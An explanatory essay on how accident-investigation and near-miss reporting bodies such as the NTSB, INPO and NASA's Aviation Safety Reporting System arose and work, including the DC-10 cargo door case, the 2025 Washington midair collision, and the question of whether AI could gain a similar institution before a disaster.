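# Institutions that learn from accidents, and whether AI can have them before a disaster

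## What a standing learning institution is

A standing learning institution is a permanent body whose job is to collect reports of failures in a dangerous activity, find their causes, spread the lessons and check that people apply them. The United States has one for transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates aviation, road, rail, marine and pipeline accidents. The American nuclear power industry founded its own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently become interested in such bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Part of that literature examines how nuclear power and aviation report and investigate incidents, with the aim of doing the same for AI accidents and near misses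 (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

A permanent body is one possible response to a disaster. Legislators or a regulator can also write a new rule, which may stay in force for decades but deals with a failure already known. Or a government can appoint a commission of inquiry, a temporary panel that investigates one disaster, reports and dissolves. Inquiries can produce far-reaching recommendations. But they are costly, slow and impractical as a routine way of learning, according to *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?*, a study of England's health care investigation branch. A standing body remains in place for the next failure. It can investigate failures too small to justify an inquiry and check years later what was done about its advice.

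The accident at Three Mile Island produced all three. On March 28, 1979, a valve at the Pennsylvania plant's Unit 2 reactor stuck open while the control-room instruments showed it closed. Cooling water escaped, the operators unknowingly made the loss worse by cutting back the emergency supply, and the core partially melted. Two weeks later the President appointed a 12-member panel, the Kemeny Commission, to investigate that one accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists many of the changes. The standing body was INPO, which the industry founded within nine months of the accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a page by NEI, the industry's trade association. INPO already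 existed when the commission made its recommendations, which refer to it as "recently created" and are reprinted in the NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989).

### Five functions

Learning from failure takes a series of tasks, and an organisation can fail at any of them. In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) divided the process inside a single company into 11 steps and four stages: investigating an incident, planning what to change, making the change, and evaluating it. Because each stage depends on the one before, they estimated the share of possible learning a company achieves by multiplying the proportions of each stage it performs correctly. A company that gets each stage right 80 percent of the time achieves 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. They surveyed Dutch safety professionals about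 the steps, and the 303 complete answers, from seven sectors, indicated that companies lost the most at the evaluation stage. The respondents were giving opinions of their own employers, and the multiplication is a modelling choice, so the result indicates where companies fail to learn but does not measure how much learning they lose.

A body that serves a whole industry has to do more than a company's safety department, because it must carry lessons between firms and examine those firms from outside. Its work consists of five functions, which are the standard for judging any such body.

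A standing learning institution starts by collecting events. Accidents and near misses have similar causes, as Drupsteen and colleagues note, and differ in whether some last defence held. People can therefore learn much of what they would from an accident by studying a near miss, but only if somebody reports it, and often nobody does. The Senate Committee on Commerce, in *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), gave 6,014 accidental releases of hazardous cargo in fiscal 1973, up from 2,200 two years earlier. It also relayed the responsible federal official's view that few carriers were reporting what they should. Nobody can tell from such figures how much of the rise came from more spills and how much from more reporting.

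Investigating causes means looking beyond the person who made the last mistake to the equipment, training and management that made it likely, and then working out what would prevent a repeat. Spreading lessons means telling operators who have not yet had the accident what the investigation found. After 1979 the NRC set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, whose job included checking whether each significant event could happen at other plants.

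Inspecting practice is necessary because organisations behave worse than their own descriptions suggest. Drupsteen and colleagues borrow Argyris and Schön's distinction between the theory a firm espouses (its manuals and procedures) and the theory it uses, and they warn that safety audits concentrating on documents test only the manuals. In 1974, American air freight had rules for dangerous cargo, but when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closely examined 70 shipments over 60 days, it found 240 violations. About 90 percent of the shipments it inspected broke the rules.

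The last function is following up on recommendations. A safety recommendation is a published, non-binding request that a named party make a specific change, so its value depends on someone tracking whether the party makes it. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* reports that recipients carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of more than 12,700 closed cases. The board has issued more than 15,500 recommendations in all, so about two thirds are known to have led to action, though recipients may still act on some of the open ones. Neither figure shows whether the changes prevented accidents. Drupsteen and colleagues treat that as a separate question, and it is harder to answer than whether a recipient complied.

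### Why the learning body is often not the regulator

A learning body may have none of a regulator's powers to write binding rules, grant licences or punish violations. The NTSB, for example, cannot issue regulations, so its effectiveness depends on timely reports and recommendations, as a speaker at a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives noted. There are three arguments for giving the job of finding out what went wrong to people who cannot order anyone to fix it, and some are better supported than others.

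One argument concerns candour. A pilot or a nurse who expects to lose a licence or a job over a report has good reason to keep quiet. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a European guide for safety specialists, lists fear of liability and self-censorship among the things that stop organisations learning. For this reason, proposals for a "safe space" in English health care would let investigators withhold what staff tell them. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* objects that reviews have found little evidence that existing incident reporting systems made patients safer, and that the idea that protected investigations would do better is untested. The protection can also keep information from patients and families who want to know the whole truth. The candour argument is plausible but unproven, at least for health care.

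After an accident, a regulator asks whether the operator complied with the rules, because it can act on violations. If everyone complied and the accident still happened, the regulator has no one to charge, even though this is when the rules most need attention. An investigator who isn't trying to assign blame can examine any cause, including the rules.

An accident investigation may lead to the regulator. From 1967 the NTSB sat inside the Department of Transportation, as did the FAA. In March 1973, according to a letter from board member William Haley that the Senate Committee on Commerce printed, the board's chairman passed on a message from a department official. The message was that the board should avoid public criticism of the FAA, and that Republican members who voted to raise the issue of the board's independence in its annual report would "be disciplined". The committee understood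 that the administration also disliked a passage in the draft on how many safety recommendations the FAA had not acted on. The pressure therefore fell on follow-up, the function most embarrassing to a regulator. Haley also wrote that nobody had tried to influence his judgement of any accident, and a second member, Francis McAdams, knew of no interference by the Secretary of Transportation in the board's substantive decisions. The committee held that the appearance of independence mattered as much as the reality, since the public would not trust an investigator that looked like an arm of the department. Congress made the board a separate agency in 1974. The principle later became international. IFALPA (2017), the federation of airline pilots' associations, records a February 2016 amendment to the world civil aviation rules that provides for the independence of accident investigation authorities.

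Separation is common but not universal. The NRC kept its office for operating data in-house, close to the people who could turn its findings into requirements. INPO is separate from the government but belongs to the industry it examines, which replaces one conflict of interest with another.

### Why disasters create institutions

Political scientists have a standard account of why such bodies so often date from a catastrophe. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three streams run through government: problems that compete for attention, policies that somebody has already worked out and wants adopted, and politics, meaning who holds office and what they believe the public wants. When the streams join, a window opens and advocates can get their proposal onto a crowded agenda. *During Disaster* (2021), by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, explains that statistics alone seldom open the window, and that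 a problem usually needs a push, such as a disaster. A companion theory addresses the long periods beforehand when policy changes little. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the "policy monopolies" of Baumgartner and Jones, stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets a hearing on it, and that keep policy mostly unchanged until they break down.

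Kingdon left the push vague, and Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined it precisely enough to study. In his 1997 definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will draw. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most of these events change which issues dominate their field, and that interest groups then work to widen the argument or contain it. The textbook example of such an event changing policy is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

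Policy responses to crises vary widely. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. They range from cosmetic gestures that mask inaction to stricter standards and reorganised government agencies. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) write that they chose cases in which regulatory change typically did follow a crisis, because they wanted to learn how it happens. The book therefore shows the forms a response can take but is little help in estimating how often crises produce one. The editors also note that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps produced no significant change in regulation, while the Acid Rain Program of 1990 was created without a preceding crisis.

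A less flattering view of this process is that crises produce hasty rules and brief attention. Anthony Downs described the pattern of attention in 1972: the public discovers a problem with alarm, sees what the solutions would cost, and loses interest. Legislators who want to act must do so before interest fades, using whatever proposal is available. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, warn that a new law is not evidence of learning, since many laws passed after a disaster simply send more money to existing programmes. They also cite research finding that accumulated experience opens windows for policy change, while single events tend not to. Birkland (2018) urged caution about the appealing idea that events speed up policies aimed at the "real" problem.

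Much of this seems right, but it affects the three responses differently. A hurried rule may address the wrong problem, and the people who asked for a commission's recommendations may lose interest in them. A permanent body at least has staff who keep working after attention fades. But it may lack the money and powers to do anything useful, since the same hurried legislature may have set those too.

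The table sets the NTSB and INPO beside two other products of Three Mile Island, the temporary commission and the office inside the regulator.

| Body | Founded | Triggering event | Who pays | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 1967; separate agency under a 1974 act | None named in its own history; Congress was merging transport agencies | Federal government | Investigates, finds probable cause, recommends; cannot regulate | Active |
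| INPO | 1979 | Three Mile Island | Nuclear industry | Reviews operating experience and feeds lessons to utilities; no government authority | Active |
| NRC office for operating data | Soon after the accident of March 1979 | Three Mile Island | Federal government | Analyses events and checks whether corrective action was adequate | In operation at the NRC's 1989 review |
| Kemeny Commission | April 1979 | Three Mile Island | Federal government | Investigated one accident and recommended | Reported October 1979 |

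### Cause or occasion

These bodies are usually created after a disaster, but it is unclear whether they require one. If they do, an industry that has not had a catastrophe will not get a learning institution, however good the case for one. If the disaster mainly determines when an existing idea is adopted, something else might prompt its adoption instead.

Kingdon's theory leans towards treating a disaster as the occasion for reform rather than its cause, since it requires a worked-out policy to exist beforehand. Some of the nuclear reforms fit, because the government had authorised resident inspectors at reactors in 1977 and expanded the programme after the accident two years later. The NTSB fits better still. According to its own history, federal accident investigation began with a statute of 1926, and the board itself came out of a reorganisation of departments. The Senate committee that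 argued for its independence in 1974 did so because of political interference. INPO fits less well, because the industry created it within months of a meltdown. A shock can also create an opportunity for reform without producing an institution. Hatz recounts how the atomic bomb led governments to consider seriously, for a few years, handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. The plan failed amid Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and excessive secrecy.

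Under Birkland's definition, an event only has to reveal the possibility of harm, so an accident that injures nobody can count as a push. Three Mile Island came close to being such an accident. It wrecked a reactor and frightened the public, but according to the NRC it had no detectable health effects.

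## From 1926: air accident investigation and the National Transportation Safety Board

Federal investigation of air accidents began with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required the Department of Commerce to investigate why civil aircraft crashed. The young aviation industry had asked for the law. At the time, anyone could buy a war-surplus plane and sell rides in it without a licence, and manufacturers believed that passengers, investors and insurers would stay away until the government set standards. A disaster also played some part. After the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up over Ohio in September 1925, Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused the armed services of negligence, and President Coolidge appointed a panel to study all of aviation. The panel endorsed civil regulation, but Congress had already spent years considering bills to establish it.

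The Commerce Department also licensed pilots and ran the radio beams they followed, so when it investigated a crash it might be investigating itself. This became a scandal after an airliner crashed in Missouri in May 1935, killing Senator Bronson Cutting. The department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee found fault with the department and its navigation aids. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave investigations to a separate three-member Air Safety Board. But much of the act dealt with routes and fares, and the airlines wanted it to protect them from cut-price competition.

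The Air Safety Board lasted less than two years. President Roosevelt abolished it in a 1940 reorganisation and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules. Two months later an airliner crashed at Lovettsville, Virginia, killing all 25 people aboard, including another senator, Ernest Lundeen. Congress did not bring the independent board back then, or in 1958, two years after a collision between airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. The collision led Congress to create a stronger regulator, the agency now called the FAA, but accident investigation stayed with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

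Another reorganisation created the NTSB in 1967 and gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, lawmakers thought a single body with a clear mission could do more for safety than separate agencies for each kind of transport. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 then cut the board's ties to the department and authorised it to evaluate other government safety agencies and conduct special studies (NTSB, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). In March 1974, while Congress was considering the bill, a DC-10 airliner crashed near Paris and killed 346 people. The crash embarrassed the FAA and may have helped the bill, but the pressure on board members that so troubled the Senate committee dated from 1973, before the crash.

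Officials therefore created the NTSB while reorganizing the government, not in response to a disaster as is commonly claimed, though the claim is partly right about the board's predecessors. The Cutting crash exposed a conflict of interest and helped to produce a separate investigator, which officials abolished in an earlier reorganization, a generation before they created the NTSB. Smaller aviation accidents were also frequent enough to give investigators permanent work, even without a catastrophe. The board still responds to more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year.

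### One investigation, from launch to reply

At about 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, half a nautical mile from a runway at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The board keeps investigators on call around the clock. For a major accident, it sends a team of specialists led by an investigator-in-charge. One of the board's five members goes with them and briefs the press. In Washington, that member was Todd Inman, a former Department of Transportation official. The board's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General determines that someone may have caused the accident intentionally.

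Investigators must first secure the evidence. Federal regulations require an aircraft's operator to notify the board immediately and to leave the wreckage and records undisturbed until the board takes custody, except where rescuers need to move something. Salvage crews pulled the Black Hawk from the Potomac River on February 6, and the board's laboratory examined the jet's cockpit voice recorder. If a company or a witness refuses to supply evidence, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

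With little more than 400 employees, the board cannot keep an expert on every engine, aircraft and air traffic procedure. It relies on the party system, under which manufacturers, operators, unions and regulators supply technical staff to an investigation. The FAA takes part in aviation cases by right, and the board chooses the other parties. The parties' representatives join working groups led by board staff and help gather and check the facts. The board does not accept lawyers or insurers as representatives, and it forbids parties to release information without permission. The parties may submit proposed findings, but only the board's staff write the analysis.

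The board can issue recommendations before it finishes an investigation. On March 7, 2025, 37 days after the collision, it sent the FAA two urgent recommendations because helicopter Route 4 left too little room between helicopters and planes using one of the runways. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them at once. That summer the board held a public hearing that ran for 33 hours over three days. The board also put more than 19,000 pages of evidence into a public docket (NTSB, 2026), so outsiders can check its conclusions against the evidence.

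On January 27, 2026, the members adopted the results at a public meeting, including 74 findings, 50 recommendations and a probable cause. The probable cause is the board's formal finding of why an accident happened, and it does not assign legal liability. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* summarises it as a combination of failures: the helicopter route ran too close to the runway, overworked controllers lost awareness of the traffic, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of instrument errors. The board listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on collision avoidance as a contributing factor. The FAA also had records of previous near misses around the airport.

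The board then tracks the replies. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing and must give reasons for any refusal. Board staff decide whether the response is acceptable, keep the recommendation open while work continues, and then close it with a judgment on what the recipient did. The board's annual report to Congress lists the recommendations to the Department of Transportation that ended in an unacceptable response.

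Few investigations are this large. In 2025 the board's members adopted 18 reports, and staff issued the other 1,418 under delegated authority. Of 1,357 aviation reports that year, six led to new recommendations. The board also counted 320 "safety actions" in aviation, its term for improvements that an investigation or study brings about without a formal recommendation.

### Why courts cannot use its reports and it cannot make rules

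Federal law prohibits using any part of a board accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Congress adopted an early version of this ban in 1934. A jury would give great weight to a finding of probable cause, even though the board does not follow courtroom procedure and the companies it criticises have no right to cross-examine its staff. If the finding could decide a lawsuit, parties would also have a strong reason to fight over the report's wording and withhold information that might hurt them.

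This protection covers only the board's report and conclusions. Lawyers can still use the factual reports of individual investigators and question those investigators under oath about what they observed. If an engineer admits a mistake to the board, the underlying facts may therefore still come up in court. The ban keeps the board from acting as an expert witness for one side, but it does little to protect the people who talk to it.

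The board can't make rules, so it doesn't have to investigate its own, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did after 1940. This also lets it recommend what it thinks safety requires and leave the FAA to weigh the expense. Regulators can fairly complain that this makes the board's job easier than theirs. The board still has a limited role in enforcement, because it hears appeals from pilots and mariners when the FAA or the Coast Guard acts against their certificates. It received 284 aviation certificate cases in 2025.

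### The DC-10 cargo door

The best-known argument for giving the board binding powers comes from two accidents with the same cause. On June 12, 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 was climbing over Windsor, Ontario, when its rear cargo door blew out. The hold lost pressure while the cabin above was still pressurised, so part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables running through it. The crew managed to land at Detroit, and all 67 people aboard survived.

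The door opened outwards, so its latches had to close completely to withstand the pressure inside. An external handle pushed locking pins into place and was meant to close only if the latches were secure. But the linkage could bend, and a baggage handler had forced the handle shut with his knee, which made the door look locked when it wasn't.

On July 6, less than four weeks after the accident, the board sent the FAA two recommendations. It asked for a change that would make it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins had engaged. It also asked for vents between the cabin and the cargo hold, so that the floor would be less likely to collapse if a door failed anyway. The FAA made neither mandatory. Its administrator, John Shaffer, informally agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that it would deal with the door through service bulletins to the airlines.

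The board did not hear about a second warning. That June, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the fuselage subcontractor, Convair, wrote a memo telling his superiors that he expected cargo doors to come open again and aircraft to be lost as a result. Convair's managers did not pass the memo on, partly because they feared their company would have to pay for the changes.

On March 3, 1974, the same type of door blew out of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The floor collapsed under a nearly full cabin and disabled the controls, and all 346 people aboard died. Workers had not strengthened the door's linkage before delivery, although McDonnell Douglas's records listed the work as done.

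An FAA order to fix the door might not have saved the aircraft, because its paperwork already falsely showed the repair as complete. Somebody would have had to inspect the mechanism. The vents better show why the FAA's inaction mattered, since they would have reduced the danger whatever had gone wrong with the door. The board had found the hazard and proposed a remedy in 1972, but it could not make the FAA act. In 1975, after the Paris crash, the FAA required airlines to protect the floors of wide-bodied jets against sudden decompression. The 1974 act introduced a duty to answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, which makes a private agreement of this kind harder to hide but does not prevent the FAA from refusing a recommendation.

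### How often people take its advice

The NTSB usually measures its success by the share of closed recommendations that recipients have carried out, which is 82 percent. In 2025, it closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 percent. Its aviation office closed 17 as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, a rate of 68 percent. Twenty-five cases in one year are too few to establish a trend, but the overall figure is clearly a poor guide to how the FAA and the airlines behave.

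The percentage has other weaknesses. A regulator can leave a recommendation open for years without lowering the percentage. A recipient can get an acceptable rating by taking a different action that the board considers good enough. A revised manual also counts as much as new equipment for an entire fleet, though the equipment is far more expensive and may save far more lives.

Fielding, Lo and Yang (2011), in *The National Transportation Safety Board*, proposed the board as a model for managing systemic risk in finance and other industries. They argued that its recommendations had been remarkably effective at reducing deaths when regulators and companies adopted them. They credited much of this success to the board's focus on investigation, without regulatory duties, and to the outside experts it can call on.

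Their argument is persuasive about how the board works but weaker on how many lives it has saved. Transport deaths have fallen since 1967, and from February 2009 until the Washington collision no large American airline had a passenger accident that killed more than one person. But over the same decades airlines acquired more reliable engines, better flight simulators and instruments that warn pilots of high ground. The board had recommended some of these improvements and had nothing to do with others. Nobody can isolate the board's contribution without a comparable airline industry that had no investigator.

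### Parties with something to lose

The party system lets a manufacturer take part in the investigation of its own product. The manufacturer may soon face lawsuits worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and its engineers know more about the equipment than the investigators do. They can answer questions selectively, or steer a working group towards a cause that suits their employer. They also learn the facts early, while victims' families and their lawyers cannot become parties.

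RAND, a policy research institute, examined the problem in *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the board commissioned. The researchers concluded that parties that were also potential defendants had an inherent conflict of interest, and that the system could be unreliable in complex accidents. They also found that the board's staff was overworked, which makes it harder to check what a company's engineers claim. They recommended that the board supplement the system with independent experts from universities and government laboratories.

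The board replies that it could not get the same knowledge quickly from anyone else, and that a company involved from the start can correct a hazard before the final report. It adds that its own staff lead the working groups and write the analysis. Parties also have conflicting interests, so they tend to challenge each other. After a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing argued that the evidence did not prove a rudder malfunction, while the airline and the pilots' union argued that the rudder had moved without the crew's command. In 1999 the board concluded that the rudder had probably reversed because of a jammed valve. The board found against the manufacturer despite the conflict, but the investigation took more than four years.

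In January 2024 a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, slightly injuring eight people. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. That June, Boeing gave reporters information about the ongoing investigation that the board had not released. The board let Boeing remain a party to the investigation but cut off its access to the investigative information the board produced. In its final report, the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and named the FAA's ineffective supervision of the company as a contributing factor.

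In these cases the board reached conclusions that a powerful party disliked. The cases cannot show how often a party has successfully hidden something, because successful concealment would leave no such record. The risk also depends on how many staff the board has to check what the parties tell it. According to the NTSB, its staff fell from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 at the end of September 2025, and it expected more departures. RAND criticized the workload more than 25 years ago, and a shrinking staff makes the board more dependent on the parties.

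### Congress and the Washington recommendations

The Washington collision revived a proposal to require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft. The NTSB has recommended this requirement since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, but the FAA has not adopted it. Aircraft in busy American airspace already have to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their own position.

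Investigators simulated what the jet's crew would have heard if the jet had carried ADS-B In with audible alerts. The first warning would have come 59 seconds before impact and a second at 35 seconds. Without the equipment, the pilots had about 19 seconds to identify the traffic, according to the head of their union, quoted in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chairwoman, told senators that ADS-B In on the jet would have prevented the accident. That assumes the pilots would have seen the helicopter and turned in time, but the extra 40 seconds would have given them a much better chance.

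Opponents objected to the cost, especially for small private aircraft. Homendy replied that portable receivers could cost as little as $400. American Airlines had already equipped 298 Airbus jets, at around $50,000 each.

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would force the FAA to require the equipment. The Pentagon endorsed the bill but withdrew its support days before the House voted, citing security risks and cost. In February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under the House's fast-track procedure.

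House leaders had a bill of their own, the ALERT Act. It covered more subjects, including controller training and helicopter routes, but left more of the equipment requirement to later FAA rule-making. Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to its sponsors that they could not support it because many of its provisions fell short of the board's recommendations. The sponsors rewrote the bill with the board's technical help. The board accepted that the new text would require actions that, once completed, would address its recommendations (NTSB, *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2026).

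The House passed the revised bill 396 to 10 in April, as CBS News reported in *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Victims' families still thought it was too weak. They argued that the technology it relied on was not ready for the market, so the industry would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to delay. The pilots' union withheld its support because the bill did not require a full ADS-B In system on commercial aircraft.

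On November 17, 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced a compromise that includes an ADS-B In requirement for aircraft that already carry ADS-B Out. According to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, they had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and they hoped to pass the legislation before the Congress ended. Nearly 22 months after the collision, neither bill had become law. Both bills would require the equipment by the end of 2031, 23 years after the board first recommended it.

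The board gave Congress a detailed standard for comparing the two bills, and its public refusal to endorse the first version of the ALERT Act helped change the text. But to get a recommendation carried out, it had to take sides in a legislative fight. The Defense Department, which had itself received some of the recommendations, had far more influence over the outcome than the board.

### Who can dismiss the board's members

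The 1974 act separated the board from the Department of Transportation, but the president still nominates its members. Congress limited the president's influence by giving members five-year terms and reserving at least two of the five seats for people outside the president's party. It also allowed the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

In May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chairman, whose term ran until the end of 2026. Experts could not remember another such firing at the agency, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). In March 2026 the White House also dismissed Inman, a Republican. It accused him of workplace misconduct, which he denied, according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by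 White House*.

Brown sued, and Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argued that the board's functions were mainly quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial, so Congress could protect its members from dismissal. It relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The court left the old exception only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). On October 31 a federal judge, Dabney Friedrich, dismissed Brown's case. She held that NTSB members also wield executive power, so Congress cannot shield them from removal, according to *Brown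 v. Trump*, a summary by Krumins, Price and Abufarha (2025, since updated).

Friedrich acknowledged that Trump had violated the statute but found that the Constitution overrode it, according to the conservative news site RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). She listed investigating accidents and issuing binding regulations among the board's executive functions. The board cannot regulate transport, so the regulations are presumably its rules for its own work, such as the duty to report accidents and preserve wreckage. If investigation is an executive function, Congress could not restore the members' protection from removal just by taking away the board's power to make those rules. The same reasoning would threaten tenure protection for any new federal investigation board, including one for AI.

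The main reform of 1974 survives, since the board is still outside the Department of Transportation and has its own staff and budget. There is also no public evidence that either dismissal changed a finding. The board criticised both the FAA and the Army in January 2026, eight months after Brown's removal. But that was before *Slaughter*, and members now vote knowing that a president can dismiss them without giving a reason.

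The party limit offers less protection than it appears to, because it caps how many members can come from one party but does not force a president to fill the remaining seats. Three members make a quorum, so a board drawn entirely from the president's party could still adopt reports. In August 2026 the vice chairman, Michael Graham, was preparing to retire. Ryan (2026) noted in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that his departure would leave three members unless another took office by October 2. With only three members, the board would lose its quorum at the next vacancy.

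## From 1975: confidential near-miss reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles. When a controller cleared the flight for its approach, the crew descended to 1,800 feet. That altitude was safe only later in the approach, and the plane hit a mountaintop in Virginia about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people aboard died. The NTSB traced the crew's decision to a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and to confusion over what controllers' terms meant.

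Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots realised their mistake only after landing and reported it to United's new internal reporting programme. United then warned its own pilots. No system existed for passing the details to other airlines, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) by NASA, the American space and aviation research agency.

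Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's reporting system, gave a different account in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from AOPA, an association of private pilots. She said United had told the FAA that the wording of approach clearances confused some of its crews, and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". NASA's histories include only the warning inside the company. If Connell is right, United had a way to report the problem to the regulator, but nobody there had the job of acting on such reports.

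The crash gave new urgency to the idea of voluntary incident reporting. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the armed forces and the industry had seen its value during the Second World War, and witnesses at the 1958 hearings on creating the FAA raised the need for a national system. The FAA opened a reporting programme on April 30, 1975, seven months before the NTSB adopted its final report on Flight 514.

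### Why pilots did not trust the FAA's programme

The FAA first offered to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The scheme's weak point was confidentiality. Reports went to FAA headquarters, and senders could use the form to request anonymity "to the extent permitted by law". The FAA acknowledged in the circular announcing the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), that an earlier programme for reporting near collisions had shown how much people's willingness to report depended on anonymity.

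Connell said the programme had received no reports after six months. William Reynard, an earlier director of the NASA system, wrote only that people in aviation had misgivings about confessing to the agency that punished them (*The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). The lack of reports can't fully explain the change, because NASA had a proposal ready by June 1975 and signed an agreement with the FAA on August 15, only three and a half months after the FAA's programme opened. The main pilots' union had also told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

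NASA could not fine pilots or suspend their licences. It also wanted the reports for its own research on human error. The FAA agreed to pay for most of the work, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on April 15, 1976. An advisory committee from the aviation industry and government helped design it, and its members then promoted it to their unions and associations.

### What happens to a report

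Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and passengers. It may describe the sender's own mistake, somebody else's, or a hazard such as a misleading chart. Connell said that about 42 percent of reports involved no rule violation, which means many people file without needing protection from the FAA.

The top of the form is an identification strip with the sender's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If something is unclear, an analyst can call the sender, which would be impossible with an anonymous tip. NASA then returns the strip with a time stamp and keeps no copy. Analysts delete or replace names, companies and other identifying details, and the airport often appears in the public database as "ZZZ". Finally, NASA destroys the original report. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of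 confidentiality under NASA's management.

The reporter gains two kinds of protection, as the current circular, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), explains. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to enforce its rules. But it can still learn about the same event from a controller or a radar record and open a case. The returned strip then becomes useful. The FAA may find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

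- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA sends those reports to the authorities with the name attached. Reporting to NASA may therefore greatly help a pilot who narrowly misses another plane, but not one who clips a wing and causes an accident. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of the error another way can still discipline its employee.

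The immunity was controversial from the start because careless pilots could escape punishment by filing a report. In the first three months, the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether it had a report on an incident the FAA was examining, and in 16 of those cases it did. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, concluded that the waiver had at most a small effect on enforcement. A large effect was unlikely, though, while the system was still new and little known.

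The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 and turned its promise not to use the reports into a regulation. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the programme. He also thought a reporting system might succeed without any waiver of punishment, but not if the regulator could use the reports. The later growth in reporting fits his view. People sent about 3,000 reports a year early on and 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), even though the FAA offered less leniency than at first. Air traffic also grew, so the comparison is only suggestive.

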